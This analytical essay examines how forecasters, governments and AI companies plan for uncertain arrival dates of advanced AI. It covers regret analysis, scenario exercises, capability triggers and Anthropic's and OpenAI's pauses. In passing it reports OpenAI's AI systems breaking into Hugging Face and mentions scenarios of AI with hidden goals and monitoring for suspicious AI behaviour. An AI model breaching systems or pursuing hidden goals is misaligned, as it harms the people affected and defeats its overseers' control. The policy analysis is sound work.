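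The same arithmetic applies to a public campaign. If a campaign doubles what the imaginary forecaster achieves if AI arrives by the end of 2030, it is worth running as long as it reduces what she would achieve after that by less than 37%. She can limit the harm by giving a range. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040, which would still be a fair statement in 2031. A failed prediction can also discredit colleagues who never made it, so a campaigner who considers only her own reputation will take too much risk.

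### One person's choice and a community's

Suppose 100 people share the imaginary forecaster's beliefs and think that effort counts 3 times as much for the early dates. Each one calculates that those dates carry 52% of the weight and decides to work on them, so nobody prepares for the dates that carry the other 48%.

The mistake is that each of them ignored the others. The first person to work on a neglected date achieves more than the hundredth. If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, the community should choose the share x of its effort for the early dates that makes

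0.52 ln(x) + 0.48 ln(1 − x)

as large as possible, and the answer is x = 0.52. So 52 people should work on the early dates and 48 on the later ones. This treats each person's work as useful for only one of the periods. It also assumes that nobody else will join, when in fact others can take up some of the later work in the 2030s. The people who work on later dates today should therefore choose things that can't wait. Taylor and MacAskill mention several that seem to fit, such as building up AI safety research in China and supporting politicians who are still in junior posts.

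A community with a portfolio like this doesn't need each member to hedge. Ord recommends that people specialise. Someone who already advises a government or works inside an AI company may achieve a great deal within two years, and a student who could run a ministry in 2040 shouldn't give that up because AI might come first. Cotton-Barratt likewise suggests separate efforts for early and late arrival, since a single strategy for both may work poorly in either case.

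The student may well feel foolish if AI arrives in 2029. Her decision could still have been right, because 48 out of 100 people were always going to prepare for something that didn't happen. But a career is a much larger share of one person's life than of a community's effort, and the formula has no term for how much she would mind. Large funders have less of this problem, so they are better placed to support projects that will probably achieve nothing.

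It is harder to tell whether current work favors early or late arrival. Ord thinks that governments, universities and civil society do far too little about early arrival. He suspects that the professionals who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, though he admits that he can't see all of their work. A reader of his essay disagreed even about the professionals, arguing that most of them are trying to make AI safe or studying problems that will take years to solve. Very few, the reader argued, are trying to delay AI, which might be the only thing that helps if it would otherwise arrive in two years. To settle this, one would have to estimate how much each project would achieve if AI arrived in 2028 and how much if it arrived in 2045, rather than count the people who say they expect AI soon.

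## Using early-arrival scenarios without predicting them

A planner who distrusts every available probability estimate can still test whether her plan would survive if advanced AI arrived early. To do this, she needs a scenario that describes one way events could go in enough detail to show what she would face. Unlike a forecast, a scenario does not need a probability attached. It can be useful even if she thinks it unlikely, because it can expose a weakness in her plan that would not show up in more likely futures.

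The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a procedure for officials to test their plans. They state how they intend to meet their objectives, run the plan through each scenario, find where it fails, and separate the fixes they can make now from those that need other people's help. They also decide what they would need to measure to know which scenario was coming.

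Suppose a ministry plans to have 500 trained AI inspectors by 2032. In its fastest scenario, leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, so the inspectors arrive three years late. The ministry could hire 30 experienced people this year and give them legal powers that the larger team later inherits. It can spot the gap without knowing how likely the fast scenario is, but it needs some idea of the likelihood to decide how much to spend on closing it.

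### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, among them Robert Lempert, developed robust decision making around 2000 for problems such as climate and water policy, where experts disagree about the probabilities or about how the system works. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions under which the plan misses its goals, revise it and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well across many futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

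One common measure is regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan in a given future. The scores and probabilities below are invented.

| Plan | AI arrives in 2028 (20%) | 2040 (50%) | 2100 (30%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 90 | 40 | 10 | 41 | 80 |
| Slow build-up | 5 | 100 | 90 | 78 | 85 |
| Adaptable | 60 | 75 | 55 | 66 | 35 |

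The slow build-up has the highest expected value, but it falls 85 points short of the emergency plan if AI arrives in 2028. The adaptable plan never falls more than 35 points short of the best, so a planner who wants to limit her regret chooses it, even though it isn't the best plan for any of the three arrival dates.

The analyst can then work out how likely the early date would have to be to change which plan has the highest expected value. If the other two dates keep their relative odds, the slow build-up is best when the chance of arrival in 2028 is below 34%, the adaptable plan is best from 34% to 56%, and the emergency plan is best above 56%. If 2028 stands for any arrival by 2030, the public evidence fits a probability anywhere from about 5% to somewhat over 50%. That range covers most of the first two bands and comes close to the third, so people who have read the same evidence could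 easily choose different plans.

Improving a plan can matter more than choosing between plans. Suppose adding a small emergency team to the slow build-up raises its score for arrival in 2028 from 5 to 45 and lowers its score for each later date by 5. Its expected value rises to 82, and it beats both other plans as long as the chance of arrival in 2028 is below 58%. Most people who disagreed about the probability could then agree on the plan.

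The main objection is that a planner who ignores probabilities can give too much weight to remote cases. If the chance of arrival in 2028 were only 1%, the original slow build-up would have an expected value of 95 and the adaptable plan 67. Each plan's largest regret would stay the same, so the planner would still choose the adaptable plan, giving up 28 points of expected value to insure against a 1% risk. If someone deleted the 2028 column, she would switch to the slow build-up, so whoever picks the scenarios has a great deal of control over the result.

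Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem in AI policy. The harm from being unprepared would be vivid and easy to blame on someone. It is harder to see the harm from preparing too much, such as rules that favour large companies over new ones, or research that nobody pursues. They warn that people can defend almost any amount of spending on precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

The objection is strong against choosing by largest regret alone, but much weaker if the analyst considers probabilities at the end, as with the 34% threshold. The planner then only has to judge whether the scenario's probability is above or below 34%. A 1% risk is clearly below it. The extra protection is worth considering when the judgment is hard, as it is for early AI.

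### The date in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is the best-known scenario of early arrival. Its title names a single year, but in early 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and his co-author Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165.

The year was also earlier than the authors' medians when the story came out. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors has explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He moved it to 2028 when the draft was nearly final, and changing the date would have meant a lot of rewriting. The group used his date because they thought a story works better if one person has the final say. The co-author considers any year between about the 15th and 85th percentiles acceptable if the authors are open about it, and gave some weight to telling people that things could get strange very soon. The co-author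 concedes that a compromise between the authors' dates would probably have been reasonable.

Another defender compares the story to a project plan. Someone who expects a project to take six months may list steps that add up to four, leaving two months for delays that nobody can name in advance. This reasoning has a sound statistical basis. Suppose AI faces ten independent obstacles, each with a 10% chance of causing a year's delay. The chance of at least one delay is 65%, and the average total delay is a year. But the history with no delays has a 35% chance, while any particular history with exactly one has less than a 4% chance. An author who writes the single most likely sequence of events will therefore leave out every delay, and events in the story will usually happen earlier than the author's own median estimate.

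One critic found it a bit disingenuous to set the story in the most likely year, and thought a date from 2028 to 2030 would have kept it relevant for longer. If 2027 passes uneventfully, the critic expects many people to conclude that the story's authors are always wrong and to miss its point. A defender replied that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious danger that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is less than 50%.

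Both sides have a point, but putting a year in the scenario's title made misreading likely. Ord notes that many news outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction, and the later reports of a delay made the same mistake. A footnote about modes and medians can do little to correct that impression. The authors could have kept the story and its dates without putting a year in the title.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project made 2027 its actual forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, barring a deliberate slowdown. If the year passes without one, the project can't defend the date as an illustration. If one does arrive, the early warning will look much better than it did when critics complained, although a single outcome can't show whether the original choice of year was wise.

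A planner can use the *AI 2027* scenario without deciding how likely it is. Ord thinks transformative AI is unlikely to arrive by 2028, but he would bet that if it did, events would look something like *AI 2027*, with a company recklessly starting a cycle of AI improving AI. A government could use the scenario to check which of its plans would be ready if AI arrived that early. It shouldn't rely on the details, because each one makes the whole scenario less likely and some have already failed to happen on schedule.

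### Government and policy exercises

The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. Its staff identified five important and uncertain factors and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the final five. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents this set, draws on more than 70 experts, and deliberately leaves out any largely benign future.

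The June 2026 update has six factors: AI's capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. It scores each from 1 to 5, and even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than today's. The update also adds a more favourable scenario for balance. Progress slows after 2028 in two of the five scenarios and continues in another two. In the fifth, "Take-Off", AI research becomes automated and expert-level systems appear from 2029. The scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new, so that officials can add their own policy and see what changes.

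The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research as a whole at least threefold. From the 512 possible sets of answers, the team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts then criticised the drafts. For instance, the team had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict, and it added an ending with a long, tense stand-off after the experts commented.

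*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, each with two endings, and sorts them by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control it. The slowest scenario is a plateau, and the fastest is a takeoff driven by AI that automates AI research.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes its scenarios year by year, so readers can check them against events. In the plateau scenario, a shortage of data and investment has flattened progress by late 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic found progress speeding up instead. A plateau could still come, but the scenario would now need to start at a later date and from a higher level of ability. The content dates from April 2025, and the Centre warns that the expected path can change substantially within a month or two.

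Sarma and colleagues reviewed existing forecasts rather than writing their own stories, and described four positions, each with its own implications for policy. People who think present methods are enough for AGI expect it between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Those who think it needs some new ideas expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think it needs an entirely new approach expect it in the 2050s or later. The fourth group thinks technical progress may be fast but expects economic change to be slow.

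| | Government Office for Science | Centre for Future Generations | Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Six factors scored from 1 to 5 | Nine yes-or-no questions | Review of forecasts and disagreements |
| Range | Five futures in 2030, with short outlooks to 2040 | Five futures with ten endings, from about 2029 to 2032 | Four positions, from the late 2020s to after 2050 |
| Early arrival | One scenario, from 2029 | One main scenario, through automated research | A contingency to prepare for now |
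| Probabilities | None | None | Other people's only |

The Centre considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, so that readers would think about each future and the decisions leading to it. Without likelihoods, readers may treat the five scenarios as equally likely or settle on the middle one. They also can't infer anything from how many scenarios end badly, because the UK team's first set deliberately excluded benign futures, and the Centre left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models cause no large-scale harm. The Centre considered such futures plausible but less useful for policymakers.

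All three exercises include a fast scenario, but these are not three independent warnings. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's twenty experts, and the Centre used *AI 2027* to help set its upper limits on computing power. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for feedback, and the British scenarios are based partly on METR's time horizons.

Sarma and colleagues go furthest in saying what to do about early arrival. They compare it to an invasion of Taiwan, for which defence planners prepare without agreeing on the odds. They would base security measures on the capabilities an AI demonstrates before its release, and keep funding research and training whatever the expected date. Help for displaced workers could begin once job losses are measurable, but governments would need to pass the laws and build the programmes years earlier.

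They also recommend deciding in advance what evidence should prompt a review, such as AI completing software projects that take people several weeks. On METR's trend, AI would reach 50% success on projects of two working weeks, taken as 80 hours, between the end of 2026 and mid-2027. But they caution against letting such signs trigger action automatically, because policy has changed little as AI has passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable. They also concede that many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready on the shortest timelines.

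The Government Office for Science makes the clearest claim that anyone has used these exercises. It writes in its foreword that departments across government tested policies against the 2023 set, but it doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. Without examples, it is hard to know whether the scenarios improved decisions or mainly gave officials a shared vocabulary. One reason forecasts have had little influence, Sarma and colleagues suggest, is that a minister who is told an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether her decision would alter it. They would prefer forecasts of what would happen under each policy.

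### What a 2030 cut-off leaves out

A scenario set that stops in 2030 covers only a small part of a wide distribution. The imaginary forecaster with three hypotheses puts 73% of her probability after that year. In both British scenarios where progress slows, transformative AI could follow in 2033 or in 2150, and an official would test a plan against the same description of 2030. That is enough for planning a three-year programme, but most of what matters for a power station, a pension system or a new university department will happen after 2030.

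The short outlooks to 2040 cover some of the right questions. In the "Slow Burn" scenario, the slowdown suggests that AI needs new designs, and a later breakthrough might surprise institutions just after they have relaxed. A department could turn this into a full test by asking what its plan would look like in 2038 if staff had left, funding had lapsed and the breakthrough then came within a year.

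The set also leaves out the earliest dates. Even "Take-Off" has expert-level AI arriving only in 2029, while the AI Futures Project gives about a 50% chance that it arrives before 2028. Those forecasters may well be wrong, but a stress test is meant to include cases the planner doesn't expect.

"Take-Off" also combines speed with nearly everything else that could go wrong. It is the only scenario with the top score for capability, and it has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. If a policy fails in this scenario, officials can't tell whether the cause was the early date, the AI's hidden goals or the arms race. Adding a version in which AI arrives just as fast but stays under control would help them find out.

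### Stating a wide distribution to non-specialists

Officials and the public rarely see a probability curve, so someone has to put it into words. The table compares four ways to do this for the two invented forecasters from the first section who share a median of 2039.

| Form of statement | Three hypotheses | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2039 | 2039 |
| 80% interval | 2028 to 2259 | 2028 to 2068 |
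| 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | 2030, 2039, 2080 | 2032, 2039, 2052 |
| Probabilities for chosen dates | 27% by the end of 2030, 21% for 2100 or later | 20% and 2% |

The interval shows the difference, which the median does not, but "between 2028 and 2259" sounds like a refusal to answer, and listeners will take both dates as firm limits unless they know that the range leaves out 20% of the probability. One reader of Ord's essay had been telling friends that AI could well come between 2030 and 2040, and most people seemed to find even that ten-year range pathetically vague.

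Another reader suggested giving the three percentiles, because American universities describe their students' test scores in a similar way and school-leavers seem to understand them. The first reader replied that for more than 90% of people, three numbers would be more confusing than two. Listeners would also need to know what a percentile is, though a speaker can avoid the term by saying "a one in four chance by 2030, an even chance by 2039 and a three in four chance by 2080".

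Ord's own suggestion, that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040, is much easier to say. The first reader thought it could work for policymakers but less well for friends. However, "can't rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% one, and people attach very different numbers to "probably". The sentence also leaves out the chance of a much later arrival, so a listener may treat 2040 as a deadline. And it isn't true of every leading group, since the medians of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the AI Impacts respondents are after 2040.

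The evidence on how people understand forecasts is mostly anecdotal. Ord believes that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, and the coverage of *AI 2027* supports him. AI Impacts asked the same question in two ways and got answers two decades apart. That result is about how people produce forecasts, not how they understand them, but it suggests that speakers should use one form when they compare forecasts.

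Giving probabilities for a few dates seems best for most audiences. The imaginary forecaster could say that transformative AI has about a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 20% chance of not arriving before 2100. She would have to define transformative AI, since listeners may otherwise imagine anything from a better chatbot to the end of the world. If three numbers are too many, she can drop the 2040 figure, because someone deciding whether a plan must cope with both early and late arrival needs only the other two.

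## How AI companies plan for an early arrival

The companies that build the most capable AI have the same planning problem as everyone else, but they know more about how fast their systems are improving and have some control over when advanced AI arrives. They publish much about their plans, but their actions are harder to check because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### Safety measures for short notice

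Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, sets out its plans for safety research in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers say they are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, in which engineers could put the safety measures in place quickly whenever they became necessary.

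Planning for an early arrival favours measures that fit the way companies already train and run models. These include training a model to refuse harmful requests, using AI to help people check another AI's work, watching for misuse, and limiting what a model can access, as a company might with an employee it doesn't fully trust. It counts against approaches that promise stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. For the imaginary forecaster, a guarantee that takes ten years has to be 1.8 times as valuable as a measure that works today. A real guarantee could easily be worth more than that, so her choice depends at least as much on whether the research would succeed.

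Shah and colleagues also leave new dangers from superintelligence to future work. They plan for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think they can wait to address the new dangers because they expect no large jump in ability without a large increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort.

That assumption does not limit how fast AI could progress. If AI takes over AI research, the inputs could grow so fast that the postponed problems become urgent within months. Shah and colleagues say AI may have to take on more of the safety work in that case. People would then depend on AI for this work when they were least able to check the results.

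The approach suits the hypothesis that current methods are enough. If a further discovery is needed, later systems may work differently, and measures built for today's training methods may not work on them. A late discovery could also cause a sudden jump, which the approach assumes will not happen. A late arrival would leave time to design new measures, but only if someone had continued the slower research.

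A company could test whether its measures are available at short notice by applying its strictest controls to its best model on an unannounced day and timing how long that takes. OpenAI had to do something similar in August 2026, when it found that a model it was still developing might be more dangerous than its existing controls allowed for.

### Triggers in place of dates

A capability trigger is a measured ability of a model that puts a commitment made in advance into effect, whatever the date. Anthropic published the first safety policy based on such triggers, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies followed.

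Triggers are useful when nobody knows when a capability will arrive, because the company doesn't have to forecast the date. It can promise strong protection against theft of its models once one of them can help an amateur build a biological weapon, whether that happens in 2027 or 2060. Staff who disagree about timelines can agree on the promise, and it requires little of the company until a model gets close to that capability.

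However, safeguards take time to build, so the trigger has to go off before the danger arrives. Suppose a company thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take people 160 hours. The safeguards take six months to build, and the company tests its models every two months, so it needs up to eight months' warning. If time horizons double every d months, it should set the trigger at

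160 / 2^(8/d) hours

With a doubling time of seven months, the trigger would be 72 hours. With four months it would be 40 hours, and with two months it would be 10. If a company set its trigger at 72 hours and the doubling time then fell to four months, it would have less than five months' warning, and up to two of those months might pass before the next test. The company therefore still has to forecast the doubling time, even though it has avoided forecasting the date. Shah and colleagues accept the need to forecast, since they would schedule safeguards using forecasts of when models will reach each threshold.

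The company must also be able to measure the ability. METR called measurements with its older tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours, and two of those three settings, 72 hours and 40 hours, are above that limit.

OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. It covers several kinds of dangerous ability, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and AI improving itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied it in August. Astra, an unreleased model, did well enough in early tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, before deciding whether the model belonged at that level.

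On 1 September, OpenAI decided that its model Astra had reached a capability level that required stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model it had placed at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Acting on "cannot rule out" is sensible when measurement is slow, because a false alarm restricts work for a few weeks, while a missed alarm could let a dangerous model loose. The policy is harder to sustain when safeguards are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework while one of its models approached the highest threshold. The changes may have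 improved the rules, but a company has the strongest motive to soften a rule when that rule is about to constrain it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Some abilities are much harder to measure than hacking. One of Anthropic's triggers concerns AI that automates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which has a bot as co-author but quotes Anthropic's documents directly, describes two ways to meet this trigger. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

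Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with two versions of "normal", the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it sustained before AI was helping much. Both comparisons require judgement, and so does estimating how much of the speed-up AI caused.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in this area. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed, but partly because of its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

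Within months, that possibility was the main issue. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI research was accelerating by a factor of less than 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR said it was plausible that the factor had passed 2 by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

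The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement error. Even with data up to October, METR's interval for the rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores implies that the true figure is about as likely to be above 2 as below it. Whether a commitment with a threshold of 2 is triggered will therefore depend largely on who makes the estimate.

The measurement is also late. Suppose a company's scores normally rise by 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles. If scores vary so much that only a gap of 6 points above the old trend is convincing, the gap takes about five months to grow that large. If models are also scored three months after the research that produced them, the company notices the change after eight months. By then it has made as much progress as it used to make in 16 months.

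Zinner traces how Anthropic described this problem in successive versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, the company added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published its assessment three days later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, compared it with Anthropic's policy. She concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

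On 10 November, Anthropic said in the next version of its prospectus that it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, its technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model didn't seem to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the first is about the company's direction and the second is about a single model.

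It is reasonable to let expectations count when measurements come late, but doing so makes the decision much harder to check. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing them. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had promised that the company would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy.

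### What happens when a trigger goes off

Anthropic planned to have strong security and close monitoring in place by the time it met the threshold. According to Zinner, its main plans are to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, do ambitious security research, systematically check whether its models have the goals it intended, and improve internal testing of its safeguards. After announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

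None of these steps requires Anthropic to stop. Its policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's central promise in 2023 was that if tests showed a model to be too risky, the company wouldn't release it until it had sufficient protections. Anthropic also promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, including the tests that would warn of the need for them, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having published the detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document, but the main version history on its website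 didn't mention it.

Companies have good reasons to revise a policy like this. The people who wrote it in 2023 couldn't have known what models would be like in 2026, and a fixed rule might force a company to spend money on the wrong protections. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision improves the policy or weakens it, especially when the company makes the change shortly before the old rule would apply. It would help if changes that weaken a commitment took effect only after a long delay, say a year.

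The possibility that a company will revise its commitments matters most if AI comes late. If a company has a 20% chance each year of weakening a given commitment, that commitment has a 41% chance of lasting four years intact and about a 1% chance of lasting twenty. This is a problem for triggers, whose appeal over a long wait is that they require little in the meantime. If transformative AI arrives in the 2040s, a promise made today will protect people only if a law or some outside body has kept it in force.

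### Targets with dates

OpenAI has set target dates as well as triggers. In autumn 2025, its goals were to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared the first goal met on time. The company describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

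OpenAI published usage figures in support. For every eight hours of human work, its researchers' agents logged the equivalent of 3.1 working days. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents still rarely did high-level planning.

Using OpenAI's agents for research doesn't show that their work was good, and "can carry out" is a much weaker claim than "reliably carries out". In October, the agents finished 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours without help. A company that defines its own target and judges whether it has met it will seldom have to announce a failure.

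A target date is also different from a forecast. A manager may set a target that the team has only a 30% chance of meeting, because an ambitious date makes people work faster. OpenAI chose its March 2028 target about two and a half years in advance. In the worst of the company leaders' predictions that Todd examined, the predicted result took three times as long as promised. The same overrun would delay OpenAI's automated researcher until around the start of 2033.

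OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. In OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, people would work with the automated researcher to make AI safe, while looking for ways to remain part of the process. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks development should go as fast as confidence in safety allows. He favours a mixture of continued development and coordinated slowdowns, and thinks voluntary frameworks may eventually have to become mandatory standards.

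Unlike the date, the condition is imprecise. If half of OpenAI's safety staff are confident in March 2028 and the other half aren't, the principle doesn't settle what to do. A planner outside the company should therefore treat March 2028 as the date OpenAI is working towards and prepare for the possibility that it succeeds. The target provides very little information about how likely success is, and none about what OpenAI would do if some discovery were still missing.

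### Pauses and pacing

Companies slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI restricted Astra soon after its AI systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also paused some reinforcement-learning work while it improved security, testing and monitoring. An incident and a dangerous test result caused these pauses, so they did not depend on any view about when AGI would arrive.

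Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons is that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it.

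On 30 November he announced specific measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did this to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour follows the company's intentions. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic said it would wait longer if the improvements weren't good enough by January. It had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

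Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. During that time, it can use the model for safety and security work if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large gain in ability. He also wants the law to mandate risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside the companies, and to let the authorities block a model that doesn't meet safety standards.

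A waiting period slows research by less than its length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work s times as fast as the old one does. A wait of w days then costs them

w × (1 − 1/s) days

of progress.

| Speed with the new model, relative to the old | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 7 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 25 days |
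| 2 times | 7 days | 38 days |

The rule slows a company most when a new model is a large advance, which is also when people most need time to study it. It hardly slows ordinary improvements. Amodei describes the rule as a small first step, and its more immediate purpose is to give people two weeks to examine the model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that Anthropic's offer is hopelessly inadequate and that companies need to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous AI is six generations of models away once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, but under the formula the total falls to six weeks if each model doubles the pace. With the same doubling, waits of 75 days would add about seven and a half months. That might be enough time to discover a serious problem, but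 probably not to solve one that had resisted years of research.

Amodei considers a complete stop impractical and undesirable. One argument for a company acting alone is that its rivals may follow. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's observation that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but points out that Anthropic's race to build better models also puts pressure on its rivals. He thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still far from good enough.

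Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see training begin. The article still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the October prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk. If this was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it at least two weeks before declaring its acceleration threshold met. In that case, meeting the threshold can't have caused the decision, although expecting to meet it might have.

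Anthropic also says it held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The delay was longer than six weeks and affected a product that customers would have paid for.

A short pause of, say, six weeks does little harm if AI is still twenty years away, and the company may keep its improved security. A pause that lasted until researchers had solved every safety problem could do more harm, depending on how much good AI could have done in the meantime.

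### Buying computing power years ahead

Companies make their largest bets on timing when they buy computing power, because they often have to sign contracts years before they know how much they will need. A hypothetical company has revenue of $10 billion a year and expects it to grow to $100 billion next year. Computing costs 60% of the revenue it supports. If the growth comes a year late, next year's revenue will be only $30 billion. The table shows what is left after paying for computing, in billions of dollars.

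| Computing power bought | Growth on time | Growth a year late |
|---|---|---|
| For $100 billion of revenue (cost 60) | +40 | −30 |
| For $65 billion of revenue (cost 39) | +26 | −9 |
| For $30 billion of revenue (cost 18) | +12 | +12 |

If the company buys enough for the full tenfold growth and the growth comes late, it loses three times the revenue it had when it signed. If it buys cautiously and the growth comes on time, it earns $28 billion less than it could have and loses customers to rivals.

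The largest purchase of computing has the highest expected profit only if growth is more than 60% likely to come on time. Each extra unit costs 60 cents for every dollar of revenue it could support, so it is worth buying if the chance of using it is above 60%. A company that would go bankrupt if the computing went unused should require a higher chance, while one that expects to fall behind permanently if it runs short might accept a lower one.

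The middle purchase never has the highest expected profit in this example, but it may be the best choice for a company that can borrow $9 billion but not $30 billion. A one-year delay also matters less if lenders are willing to wait. If revenue reached $100 billion in the second year and the computing bill stayed the same, the company that bought the most would make a $40 billion profit and recover its loss.

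Anthropic faces this problem on a large scale. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that by 30 September 2026 the company had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that pace. Part of the total may be avoidable, since Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts Anthropic's unavoidable payments at $417 billion or more and says that contracts it could cancel or has only planned would nearly double that.

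Customers mostly pay Anthropic for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower-than-expected growth could therefore leave it short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

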